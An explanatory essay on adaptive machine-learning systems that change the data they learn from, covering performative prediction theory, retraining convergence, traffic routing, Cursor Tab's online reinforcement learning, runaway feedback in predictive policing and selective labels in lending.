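# Adaptive systems that change the environment they learn from, and the limits of constraints fixed in advance

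## The learning loop and what it means to constrain it

An adaptive system changes its behaviour in response to data. In machine learning, the part that changes is usually a model, a program whose outputs depend on a large set of numbers called parameters or weights. A training procedure adjusts these numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. When people act on a model's outputs, they often change the source of those examples, which most of the theory assumes is fixed. For example, a bank may charge an applicant a higher interest rate because its credit model rates them as risky. The higher rate makes default more likely, and if the applicant defaults, the bank adds that default to the data it uses to train its next model.

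In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would alter the economy it described and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), begins with his argument and uses the term "performativity" for this influence of a prediction on the thing it predicts. In machine learning the effect repeats, because the next model learns from the altered world and then alters it again. Designers who want to keep such a system within limits mostly set those limits before they deploy it, based on the world at that time. How much such limits can control depends on how the loop works.

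### One turn of the loop

Suppose a town has two ways across, a river road and a ring road, and a company runs a traffic app there. Overnight, the company deploys a model that predicts the river road will be clear at eight in the morning. The app displays this forecast, and some drivers who would have taken the ring road switch, so the river road fills up. The drivers' phones send back their speeds, which the company stores. The next night, the training procedure refits the model's weights to data showing a slow river road at eight, and the company deploys the updated model.

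The *learner* here is the model together with its update rule, the procedure that uses new data to change the model. The *environment* is everything outside the learner that responds to its outputs and supplies its data. This includes the drivers, the roads, rival apps, and perhaps a council that retimes the traffic lights after complaints. The *feedback loop* is the cycle in which the learner's outputs change the environment, the changed environment supplies new data, and that data changes the learner.

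Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give traffic forecasts as an example of self-negating prediction, since a forecast of a clear road attracts the cars that make it false. Other predictions are self-fulfilling. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works, gives a hospital example of each. In the first, a model rates a discharged patient as likely to return, so staff arrange follow-up care, the patient stays well, and the forecast looks wrong. In the second, a model rates a patient as likely to die, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient dies, and the forecast looks right. In both cases, recorded accuracy is a poor guide to the model's quality.

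Real navigation services have the same parts as the imaginary app. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) describes forecasts that combine past traffic patterns with live data from phones, and a router that sends drivers another way when the model predicts congestion. To measure how such services affect traffic, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They took real route recommendations from Google Maps, TomTom, Bing Maps and Mapbox and raised the share of drivers who followed them from none to all. In heavy traffic, full adoption reduced the number of road segments in use by 4–7% in Milan, 10–14% in Rome and 12–14% in Florence, compared with no adoption. In Florence, the share of carbon emissions on highways and main arteries rose from 18% to 36%. The simulation covers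 only half the loop, because the services planned for typical traffic and never received data on the resulting jams.

### Change from inside the loop and from outside

*Endogenous change* is change in the data that the learner's own deployment causes. *Exogenous change* would have happened without the deployment. In Fybish and Susnjak's medical examples, an ageing population is exogenous change for a hospital's model, while a triage model that alters which patients turn up causes endogenous change. The pandemic was an exogenous change for Google Maps. Lau reports that worldwide traffic fell by up to 50% in early 2020, and Google responded by making its models favour the last two to four weeks of traffic over anything older. This was a sensible response to a lockdown, but it seems less suitable as a general practice, because the current forecasts did most to shape the traffic in those most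 recent weeks.

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put both kinds of change into one formula. Write θ for the model's parameters, and D(θ) for the *distribution map*, the function that gives the distribution of data that deploying θ produces. At time t the data come from

$$D_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,D(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

where $P_t$ is a distribution that the model cannot affect and $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1, is its share of the mixture. At 0 all the change is endogenous, at 1 all of it is exogenous, and Lee and Zrnic start from the observation that real deployments are rarely purely one or the other. (Whether repeated retraining ever settles down in such a setting is a mathematical question, and the answer turns largely on how strongly D(θ) responds to θ.)

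The formula separates two effects that overlap in real traffic. A driver who has never installed the app seems to belong in $P_t$, but she is still slowed by the drivers the app sent to the river road. The company also does not observe the two terms separately. It gets one list of speeds, and slow traffic on a Tuesday could be caused by the forecast or by a burst water main.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper on reinforcement learning (training by reward, without labelled answers), cut the matter more finely, and list four sources of change after deployment:

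- The agent's own actions change what it will meet next. Lyft's ride-matching system is their clearest case: sending a driver to a passenger moves the driver, and so changes which matches are possible afterwards.
- The environment's dynamics change for outside reasons, such as seasons, ageing hardware or new regulation.
- Goals evolve, because the people in charge revise what they want to reward.
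- Novelty emerges, in the form of situations that no finite training phase contained. Some of these are rare disasters that an agent may wrongly treat as impossible.

The agent's own actions cause endogenous change and outside dynamics cause exogenous change, but the list's other two entries, changed goals and novelty, don't fit this division. A council that comes to care more about quiet streets than short trips has changed the goal even if traffic stays the same. Novelty can come from outside, as with a flood, or from the agent's own actions, as with a traffic pattern that exists only because of the app. Behdin and colleagues use the list to argue that many deployed agents should never stop learning.

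### Learning without touching the weights

Retraining changes a model's weights. A system can also behave differently with the same weights when its input changes, such as the conversation so far or a file of notes from earlier jobs. Traffic forecasting is a simple example. According to Google's developer documentation, forecasts for short routes depend largely on live data, while those for the distant parts of longer routes depend more on historical patterns. A jam can therefore affect the forecast almost at once through the inputs, and again later when retraining changes the weights.

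Behdin and colleagues define the update rule, which they call a learning rule, broadly enough to include both. It is any map from the history of actions and observations to a distribution over policies, where a policy is a way of choosing actions. Learning through context can in principle count, but they leave open whether a context window, the limited amount of material a language model can read at once, is long enough for an agent to work out which of its past actions worked.

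On this account, an agent stops learning when it settles on one policy for good. The account's small example is a network with 64 adjustable numbers. The network stops learning if the size of each training step shrinks to zero, because the numbers then freeze, but it keeps learning if a second procedure retunes the step size so that it never reaches zero. An agent arguably also keeps learning if a company freezes its weights but leaves it a notes file.

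### A loop of two hours

Cursor Tab, a tool that predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit, shows how short the loop can be. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025), the company's own account, the tool handles over 400 million requests a day. The company sends a new version of the model to users, records which suggestions they accept, uses that record to update the model, and sends out the next version. Rolling out a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. If requests arrive at an even rate, that is 25 to 33 million requests per cycle and 12 to 16 cycles a day.

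Cursor hurries because it trains with policy gradient methods, which use the actions a policy took to estimate how to improve that policy. Each update makes the earlier data stale, so the company needs data from the new version before it can update again.

Jackson and colleagues report that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Those figures are evidence that the loop did what the company wanted, but not that the suggestions changed how programmers write code. Behdin and colleagues class novelty as the main source of change for Cursor Tab and the influence of its suggestions on programmers as only implicit. A milder endogenous effect is built in, because each new version makes different suggestions and the company can record acceptances and refusals only for suggestions that somebody saw.

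### Where a constraint can sit

A designer can constrain an adaptive system's outputs, its effects in the world, its objective or its update rule. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Parth Thakkar that GitHub Copilot, a code completion tool, used a separate small model to score each candidate suggestion and showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. This constrained Copilot's outputs without changing the underlying model.

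Cursor put its limit into the objective. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues set out, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. Training then pushes the model away from suggestions with worse odds than that. The filter blocks every suggestion with a low score, although the score is only an estimate. The reward blocks nothing, and produces a tendency whose strength depends on how well the training went.

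Constraints on effects are harder to enforce than constraints on outputs. A programmer can enforce "Never route a car down School Lane between eight and nine" with a line of code, because it constrains only the traffic app's outputs. A limit of 200 cars an hour on School Lane constrains an effect, and nobody can check it from the outputs alone, since the number of cars depends on how many drivers follow the app and on what all the others do. Accounting for a goal in each output also doesn't guarantee that the total effect will meet it. In Cornacchia and colleagues' simulations, TomTom's eco-routing took fuel use into account in choosing each route, yet as adoption rose, total emissions followed much the same course as with services not designed to do so.

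Constraints on the update rule, such as "retrain at most once a week" or "move no weight by more than a set amount in one update", limit how the learner changes but don't specify what it changes into.

### Fixed, in advance, and with what guarantee

A *fixed constraint* is a limit that designers specify before deployment and do not revise afterwards. Its threshold can still move even if its wording stays the same. Under the rule "No street may carry over 10% more traffic than last year", the limit depends on last year's traffic, which the app helped produce. A street that reached the limit every year would more than double its traffic in eight years.

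A constraint is fixed fully in advance only if its designers settle the terms, measurements, thresholds and response to a breach before deployment, so that nobody has to exercise judgement later. The rule "Send no unsafe volume of traffic down residential streets" can stay unchanged for decades and still fail this test, because somebody has to decide what volume is unsafe.

A fixed policy is attractive because engineers can test it. But Behdin and colleagues argue that a frozen policy either degrades as the world changes or needs people to step in, and they reject the view that testing it exhaustively and cataloguing its failures before release makes it safer. Endogenous change adds another difficulty because the system's influence grows with its use. In Cornacchia and colleagues' simulations, the variety of routes rose slightly at low adoption and fell below its starting level only after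 adoption passed a threshold somewhere between 25% and 50% of drivers. A pilot with a fifth of the town's drivers would therefore have wrongly suggested that wider use increases variety.

People also use "guarantee" to mean different things. Under the stronger kind, the limit holds at all times in every environment of a stated class. The weaker kind only bounds the probability of a breach by some small number δ. That probability is defined relative to a distribution. If engineers estimate δ on traffic from before the launch, and the launch replaces that traffic with D(θ), the bound describes traffic that no longer exists. The risk also accumulates over updates. If each update independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breach, then at twelve updates a day, the chance of at least one breach within a year is about 99%.

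*Designing for perpetual control* opens with a 2024 remark by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who likens the hope for a device that will "always guarantee that the new iteration is just as safe" to the hope for perpetual motion. The comparison still needs an argument to support it, and it applies only to a guarantee that covers every case. An engineer who asks for a small δ over a stated period is making a much more ordinary request.

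### Wiener's version of the problem

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), anticipated most of this before there was much machine learning. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) discusses checkers programs that learn by reviewing past games and adjusting how much weight they give to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs could beat the people who had programmed them. They "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers, Wiener wrote, even though the list of features they could weigh was fixed.

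Losing complete control would matter less if people could always step in, but Wiener thought they might do so too late. Even if people could understand how these machines worked, understanding could take longer than the machines took to act, and by then criticism would no longer matter. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles are sound but he cannot stand because he gets no signal about the position of his limbs. An operator with an off switch but no timely information has the same problem. Wiener also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

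By Cursor's current figures, a team that met once a week to review the model would find it 84 to 112 updates further on each time. That gap is Cursor's choice, because the company sets the pace of its own releases and can halt them.

Wiener concluded that where people cannot intervene in time, they "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. They must therefore get the purpose right in advance, and the same article contains a reason to doubt that anyone can. Writing about machines that might one day run a war, Wiener observed that by the time they had gathered enough experience to train on, the techniques of war would have changed so much that the experience would no longer apply.

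Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, disagreed in the same journal that September. In the passage that Today in Science History reproduces, he held that a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's own, "as specified in advance", or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. The two were partly talking about different things. Samuel was right about the update rule, which he had written and the program did not alter, but no programmer had written down the resulting play, and Wiener was right about that. Both were arguing from a game whose rules stay the same however well the program plays, whereas the drivers in the traffic app's town respond to what the app has learned.

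## What happens when each retrained model changes its own data

Morgenstern thought that the influence of forecasts made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can still come true after people react to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the argument for a quantity between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote. When a forecaster publishes the prediction ŷ, the outcome is R(ŷ). Plotted in a square, R is a curve from the left edge to the right edge, and the outcome equals the prediction along one diagonal. If R has no jumps, the curve must touch that diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at that point is correct.

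The argument proves that a correct forecast exists but doesn't show how to find one. Companies usually look for one by retraining, and whether this works depends on how strongly people respond to the forecasts.

### Three versions of the traffic app

Suppose the traffic app publishes a single number, the count of cars it expects on the river road between eight and nine. Every night, the company refits the forecast to that morning's count. It uses squared loss, the square of the gap between forecast and count, so the best fit to one morning is simply that morning's count. Suppose also that 1,000 cars would come if the app forecast an empty road, and that each extra car in the forecast keeps half a car away:

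$$\text{traffic} = 1000 - 0.5 \times \text{forecast}$$

If the app first forecasts 800 cars, 600 come. It then forecasts 600, and 700 come. The next forecasts are 700, 650 and 675, and they settle near 667, the only forecast that matches the number of cars that then come (1,000 minus half the forecast). Each error is half the size of the one before.

If drivers respond more strongly, so that traffic is 1000 − 1.2 × forecast, a correct forecast still exists, at about 455. But if the app starts at 500, its next forecasts are 400, 520, 376, 549 and 341, and each error is 20% larger than the last. The formula eventually gives a negative number of cars. If traffic stops at zero instead, the app ends up alternating between a forecast of zero, when 1,000 cars come, and a forecast of 1,000, when none come.

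In the third version, a quarter of drivers ignore the app and turn up as they would for a forecast of zero. Only the other three quarters respond to the forecast, so the factor falls from 1.2 to 0.9, which allows the forecasts to become accurate. They run 500, 550, 505, 546, 509 and settle slowly near 526, with each error a tenth smaller than the last.

### When retraining settles

Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues turned this kind of calculation into a general theory in 2020, under the name performative prediction. Its central object is the distribution map D(θ), and its definitions separate the model that someone scores from the model that produced the data. The risk of a model θ on a distribution D is its average loss on data from D. Its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

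$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta))$$

Repeated retraining picks, at each round, the model with the lowest risk on the data from the previous deployment:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_k))$$

A *performatively stable* model is one that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data it produces. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk.

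Fybish and Susnjak distinguish two ways D(θ) can change. In covariate shift, a deployment changes the inputs but not their relation to the outcome. In concept shift, the relation itself changes. Follow-up care for the patients a model flags causes concept shift, because the same symptoms then lead to fewer readmissions. People can also cause concept shift on purpose. *Strategic Distribution Shift of Interacting Agents via Coupled Gradient Flows* (Conger, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) cites a case from Colombia, where people misreported their circumstances to influence a poverty score that the government used to distribute aid. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) connects such gaming with Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, but treats performative prediction as the broader subject. The traffic app fits that view, since its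 drivers change roads without trying to influence the forecast.

The convergence theorem, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present it, has three assumptions:

- The loss is strongly convex in the parameters. For any fixed data, the graph of the loss is a bowl with a single lowest point, and its sides curve upward at a rate of at least μ.
- The loss is smooth in the data. If a data point moves by one unit, the slope of the loss, which tells training which way to adjust the parameters, changes by at most β.
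- The distribution map has limited sensitivity. If the parameters move by one unit, the data distribution moves by at most ε. The theorem measures this as the average distance that data points would have to travel, by the cheapest route, to turn one distribution into the other.

If ε is below μ/β, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/μ. This is because changing the deployed parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Since the loss has curvature μ, its minimum then moves by at most εβ/μ. When that number is below one, each round brings any two starting models closer together, so they converge to the same model.

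For squared loss in the traffic app, μ and β are both 2, so the threshold for ε is 1. The three versions have ε values of 0.5, 1.2 and 0.9, so the theorem covers the first and third, which settle. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that dropping any one of the three assumptions removes the guarantee. For example, a loss that is convex but not strongly convex may be so flat near its minimum that a small change in the data moves the best model a long way.

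The theorem covers every kind of response, so it can be stricter than a particular case requires. In the version with factor 1.2, if the company moved its forecast only halfway towards each new count, the forecasts would go from 500 to 450 to 455 and stay there. Half steps work here because the forecast is self-negating, which makes full steps overshoot. If each extra car in the forecast instead attracted 1.2 more cars, any step towards the latest count, however small, would move the forecast away from the correct one.

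Companies also have only samples of D(θ), and must decide how many to collect before each release. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two schedules. *Greedy deploy* releases a new model after every data point, while *lazy deploy* collects many data points under one model and improves the next one offline. Both converge under the same condition on ε. The greedy schedule works well when the response is weak. The lazy one converges faster when the response is strong, but needs more data. Cursor uses a form of lazy deploy when it gathers up to two hours of requests for each version.

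### A stable model need not be the best one

In the traffic app, the stable forecast is exactly right, so no other forecast can beat it. This changes once outcomes are partly random.

Take a coin whose bias depends on a signal x, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A model observes x and predicts that the chance of heads is ½ + θx. The true chance is

$$\tfrac12 + (\mu + \varepsilon\theta)\,x$$

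where μ is now the coin's own bias, with no connection to the curvature of the loss, and ε is the strength of its response to the prediction. Let μ be 0.1 and ε be 0.2. Without any influence from the model, the coin lands heads 60% of the time when x is +1. If the model leans further towards heads, the coin follows by a fifth as much.

Retraining settles where the prediction matches the true chance, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.125. For x = +1, the stable model predicts a 62.5% chance of heads, and heads come up 62.5% of the time.

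To find the optimal model, write out the average squared error on the data that the model itself produces:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \tfrac14 - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$$

The loss is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.167. The optimal model predicts a 66.7% chance of heads, although heads come up only 63.3% of the time. Despite this error, it has the lower loss, 0.2333 against 0.2344.

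The optimal model has a lower loss than the stable one because squared error has two parts here. One comes from the gap between the predicted and true chances, and the other from the randomness of the coin, which no prediction can remove. The stable model has no gap, but its coin contributes 0.2344. The optimal model exaggerates, which adds a gap worth 0.0011 but makes the coin more predictable by pushing it further from fifty-fifty, cutting the randomness to 0.2322. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of lowering loss *steering*, as distinct from learning. A company that rewards a learner for low performative risk rewards both.

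The difference in the coin example is tiny, but it can be arbitrarily large. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a case in which the only stable model is the worst model available. Their example is only a formula, so here it is applied to a shop. Let θ be the amount a shop spends on promoting a product, between 0 and 1, and let z be the demand for it. The shop's profit is θz − ½θ², and the loss is the negative of the profit. Demand depends entirely on promotion, with z = 0.75θ, but the shop's analyst doesn't know this.

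The shop starts with full promotion, so demand is 0.75 and profit is 0.25. The analyst assumes demand will stay at 0.75 and calculates that cutting promotion to 0.75 would raise profit to 0.28. The shop makes the cut, demand falls to 0.56, and profit falls to 0.14. The analyst refits the model to the new demand and recommends another cut. This continues until the shop has no promotion, no demand and no profit. That point is stable because a shop with no demand has no reason to promote.

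The theorem's assumptions all hold here. The ratio μ/β is 1 and ε is 0.75, so the theorem guarantees that the shop will reach the worst possible result. The same happens for any ε between half the threshold and the threshold. A fixed constraint that admitted a new model only when it beat the current one on the latest data would not prevent this, because each of these cuts passes that test.

### Searching for the optimal model

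A company can check whether its model is stable by collecting current data, training on them and seeing whether any model does better on them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because nothing in the data it produces contradicts it. No such check exists for optimality, because the company can't in general tell from the deployed model's data how a different model would do once people had responded to it.

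One way to find out is to deploy slightly different models and compare the results. Lee and Zrnic analyse a version in which the company moves the parameters slightly in a random direction for half of the population, and by the same amount in the opposite direction for the other half. The difference in loss shows which way to move the parameters. This seems reasonable for credit scores, but the traffic app's two groups would share the same roads, so each group's jams would affect the other's results.

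Searching by small steps also works only if the performative risk has no local minimum worse than its global minimum. Miller and colleagues show that the risk is convex, and so has no such minimum, if the sensitivity ε is at most μ/(2β), half the threshold for retraining, and the distribution map satisfies *mixture dominance*. Under mixture dominance, deploying any model between two others yields data that produce no more loss than the corresponding blend of the two models' data.

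If the performative risk isn't convex, the company has to explore more widely. After each deployment, it sees the whole resulting distribution rather than a single score, so it can calculate how every other model would have done on those data. It remains uncertain only about how the data would have shifted under those other models. Still, every trial exposes people to a model that the company may expect to be worse.

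The company can also estimate how people respond and use that estimate to choose its parameters. Miller and colleagues propose first fitting a model of the distribution map, then choosing the parameters that would be best if that model were exactly right. This method works especially well when a deployment shifts the whole distribution by an amount proportional to the parameters. The performative risk can then be convex however strong the response is.

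In the traffic app, for example, retraining diverges with the factor of 1.2, but two mornings of data are enough to find the correct forecast. A forecast of 500 brought 400 cars and a forecast of 400 brought 520, so each extra car in the forecast keeps 1.2 cars away, and the correct forecast is 1000/2.2, or about 455.

The estimate is good only if nothing else changed between the two mornings. If a burst water main had kept 60 cars away on the second, the company would have estimated the factor at 0.6. Much current work therefore deals with distribution maps that nobody knows in advance. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) seeks convergence guarantees under less restrictive assumptions about the data and the loss. It builds on PerfGD, an earlier algorithm that uses the record of past deployments to approximate how the data will change after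 the next one. According to the paper, estimating the shift matters because an update that ignores it can look desirable on current data and do harm after deployment, as it did for the shop.

### When part of the change comes from outside

Perdomo and colleagues' theory treats the model as the only cause of change. Lee and Zrnic remove this restriction by using a mixture in which a share α of the data comes from a distribution P that the model cannot affect. The mixture changes the convergence result in two ways, one favourable to the learner and one not.

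The favourable one is that outside data dilute the response. In round t, retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most

$$\frac{(1-\alpha_t)\,\varepsilon\beta}{\mu}$$

so the condition for stability weakens from ε < μ/β to ε < μ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest outside share in any round. This is the general form of the third traffic example. With a quarter of drivers ignoring the app, the threshold rises from 1 to about 1.33, and a response of 1.2 falls below it.

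The unfavourable one is that the stable model now moves. If P changes from round to round, so does the best fit, and retraining on yesterday's data always aims at yesterday's target. Lee and Zrnic therefore measure performance by *regret*, the total over all rounds of how much worse the deployed model did than the stable model of the same round. They prove that the regret of repeated retraining is at most

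$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\left(\text{starting distance} + \text{total movement of the stable model}\right)$$

where γ is the largest contraction factor over the rounds and L limits how quickly performative risk changes with the parameters. If the outside world stands still, this bound stays the same however long the system runs. If the stable model keeps moving by a similar amount every round, the bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the guaranteed average performance never improves.

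The outside world and the loop together determine how far the stable model moves. Suppose that a quarter of the data comes from outside, the contraction factor is 0.9, and a new housing estate raises the average of the outside component by 40 cars. Under Lee and Zrnic's bound, the stable forecast can move by up to 100 cars. In the traffic app it would move by only about 5, because drivers who see a higher forecast stay away and cancel most of the change. In a self-fulfilling loop of the same strength, where a higher forecast attracts more cars, it would move by the full 100. A loop that only just meets the stability condition can therefore greatly amplify a modest change from outside.

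Lee and Zrnic tested the theory on credit scoring, using records of whether 30,000 people defaulted on their card payments. They simulated applicants who adjust the features they can change to improve their scores, and mixed them with others who don't respond. A larger share of non-responders led to more regret when that group's average features jumped at random every round, and to less regret when those features stayed fixed. Both results are consistent with the theorem, but the applicants followed a formula that Lee and Zrnic chose, so the test provides little evidence about how real borrowers respond. They also describe their assumptions about the loss and the distribution map as still fairly restrictive.

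### Environments with memory

The theory so far also assumes that deploying the same model always leads to the same distribution, whatever came before. Drivers have habits, though, and a forecast may take days to have its full effect.

Suppose that in the version with factor 1.2, traffic moves each morning only halfway from the previous day's level to the level that the current forecast would eventually produce. If the company retrains every night, the forecasts now settle quickly near 455. If it retrains every fourth night, they swing more and more widely, because traffic has almost fully responded before each update. Because the response is slow, a company that measured the effect of a new forecast after one morning would estimate the factor at 0.6, half its true value.

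Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey covers several extensions of this kind. In 2022, Gavin Brown and colleagues proved that retraining still converges when the data depend on earlier deployments, provided sensitivity stays within a suitably extended limit. In 2024, António Góis and colleagues studied what happens when users lose trust in a model because its predictions are inaccurate. Such a loss of trust might limit the traffic app's swings, since drivers would probably stop following forecasts that were wrong every morning.

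In *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) treat the whole cycle of sampling, training and prediction as one transformation that turns each round's data distribution into the next. They give conditions under which the model's errors shrink towards zero and conditions under which the errors spread without limit. One of their examples is a house-price model that learns from sales it helped to bring about. If buyers and sellers follow its predictions closely, the recorded prices come to match them, and the error falls even if the model has learned nothing more about what the houses are worth.

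### Neural networks, and whether a stable point is good for anyone

Large modern models don't satisfy the theorem's first assumption. The loss of a neural network isn't a single bowl in its weights, and networks with different weights can make identical predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) deals with part of this by making the data distribution depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This is more realistic, because drivers respond to the forecast they see, not to the weights. It also simplifies the mathematics, because squared loss is a single bowl in the prediction even when it isn't one in the weights. Each round of the idealised procedure still requires the best possible network for the current data, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee finding. For a system like Cursor Tab, nobody has measured ε to compare it with a threshold, so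 the theory is more useful for explaining possible failures than for ruling them out.

Even an optimal model is optimal only as measured by its loss function. A model can have low performative risk and remain stable under retraining even if its forecasts of patients' deaths help cause those deaths.

Conger and colleagues show that a retraining loop can converge while the population changes for the worse. They model how the whole distribution of people's attributes changes as people respond to an algorithm, influence one another and change for other reasons, while the algorithm retrains. In one setting the algorithm's objective aligns with users' interests, as with recommendations, and in the other the two compete, as with credit scores. The process provably reaches a steady state in the first setting, and also in the second if either the population or the algorithm adapts much faster than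 the other. Yet in their simulations of the competitive setting, retraining polarised the population. They warn that an algorithm that accounts only for changes in the average can polarise people in this way and leave some at a disadvantage.

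## How a learner can destroy the evidence it learns from

The theory of repeated retraining assumes that after each deployment the company gets a fair sample of the resulting data, with an outcome attached to every case. The traffic app nearly meets this assumption because phones report speeds from both roads, but many other systems don't. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and police find few crimes on streets they don't visit. Retraining can then settle on a model while the data that would reveal its errors disappear.

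### Patrols that find crime where they look

Predictive policing software uses records of past incidents to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process as an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers districts A and B. Red balls stand for recorded crime in A, and black balls for recorded crime in B. Each morning she draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour.

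Suppose the urn starts with one red ball and one black, and both districts have so much crime that every patrol finds some. On the first day, each district has a 50% chance of a visit. If the officer draws red, she adds another red ball, and A's chance rises to 2/3. A second red draw raises it to 3/4 and a third to 4/5. The urn then holds four red balls and one black, although the districts are identical. The chance of three reds is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4, and three blacks are equally likely, so half of such towns would have a four-to-one split after three days.

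With equal crime rates, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. If it starts with many balls, the share usually stays close to where it began. Oakland's two regions with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. If their true rates were equal, an urn that started with those numbers would probably settle within three percentage points of its starting share of 62%. An officer who chose her district by tossing a fair coin would instead learn that the rates were the same.

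Unequal rates lead to a more extreme result. If a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, the share of patrols sent to B approaches 100%, with probability one. B's balls multiply slightly faster, and each new one makes another visit to B more likely. But the theorem describes only the limit, and the urn approaches it very slowly when the rates are this close. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, and ignoring chance variation, it would take about 2.9 million patrols for B to reach two thirds of the balls. The takeover is faster if the rates differ more or if old records expire.

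Ensign and colleagues also simulated the two Oakland regions for 1,000 days, using estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day and giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would have given the first region 56.7% of them, but it ended up with all of them.

Real systems also use crimes that residents report, and these don't depend on where the police went. If reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, the formula from Ensign and colleagues puts the first region's share at about 60%, which is still wrong, but far less so. In their simulations, however, PredPol, a commercial product, still seemed open to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

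Their correction filters out discovered incidents in proportion to how often the police visit each district. If A gets 90% of patrols and B gets 10%, the filter drops 90% of the incidents that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. Suppose the districts have the same crime rate and 100 patrols find 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The filter then keeps nine from each, so the data show equal rates again. In the simulations, the filter made PredPol's forecasts fluctuate around the correct ratio without any change to PredPol.

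The filter discards 82 of the 100 records in that example. It also needs some patrols in both districts, because no reweighting can recover crimes from a district that nobody visits. It assumes that patrols find crime at a rate that matches the true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime reporting is noisy and skewed by area, and that their solution might not work if this assumption fails.

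### Applicants the bank turns away

A lender faces a stricter form of the same difficulty. It sees every application but learns about repayment only from the people it accepts, a situation statisticians call *selective labels*. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that retraining on accepted cases alone can end as far from the right model as the range of allowed models permits, even if the model doesn't affect anyone's behaviour.

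The proof uses a small example. A bank's applicants come in two groups, one with 90% of the population and one with 10%, and everyone in both would repay. The model has a single parameter θ, between 0 and some maximum. The small group's score is θ, the large group's is −θ, and the bank accepts anyone with a score of at least zero. The best model on complete data is θ = 0, where the bank accepts everyone. At any positive θ, it rejects the large group.

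If the bank starts with a positive θ, its records contain only members of the small group, all of whom repaid. Retraining therefore raises θ to its maximum. If that maximum is 5, the average loss on accepted applicants is 0.007, compared with 0.69 for the model that accepts everyone. The average loss on all applicants is 4.5, because the bank turns away nine out of ten applicants who would have repaid.

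The example is contrived because the model cannot give both groups a high score. But the same records would also mislead a more flexible model, since they contain no data about the rejected group.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a cautious form of retraining in which the bank uses actual outcomes for accepted applicants. For each rejected applicant, it uses similar people it accepted earlier to set a lower and an upper limit on the chance of repayment, then trains against the worse case. For example, if the chance of repayment changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of a suitably rescaled credit score, and accepted applicants one unit away repay 60% of the time, then the rejected applicant's chance lies between 45% and 75%.

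This procedure need not converge, but it stays near the stable model that full information would produce. The distance is eventually at most

$$\frac{\kappa}{1-\varepsilon\beta/\mu}$$

where κ is the largest error that the missing outcomes can cause in one round, and εβ/μ is the contraction factor from the convergence theorem. If that factor is 0.9, errors of one round can build up to ten times their size. A lender that rejects few people or has narrow limits gets a small κ.

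In a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, the average gap between the limits for rejected applicants shrank to about eight percentage points, and the method ended closer to the stable model than the alternatives did. One alternative, which reused data from earlier deployments, did almost exactly as badly as training on the latest accepted applicants. This suggests that old data help little if the old models had similar blind spots.

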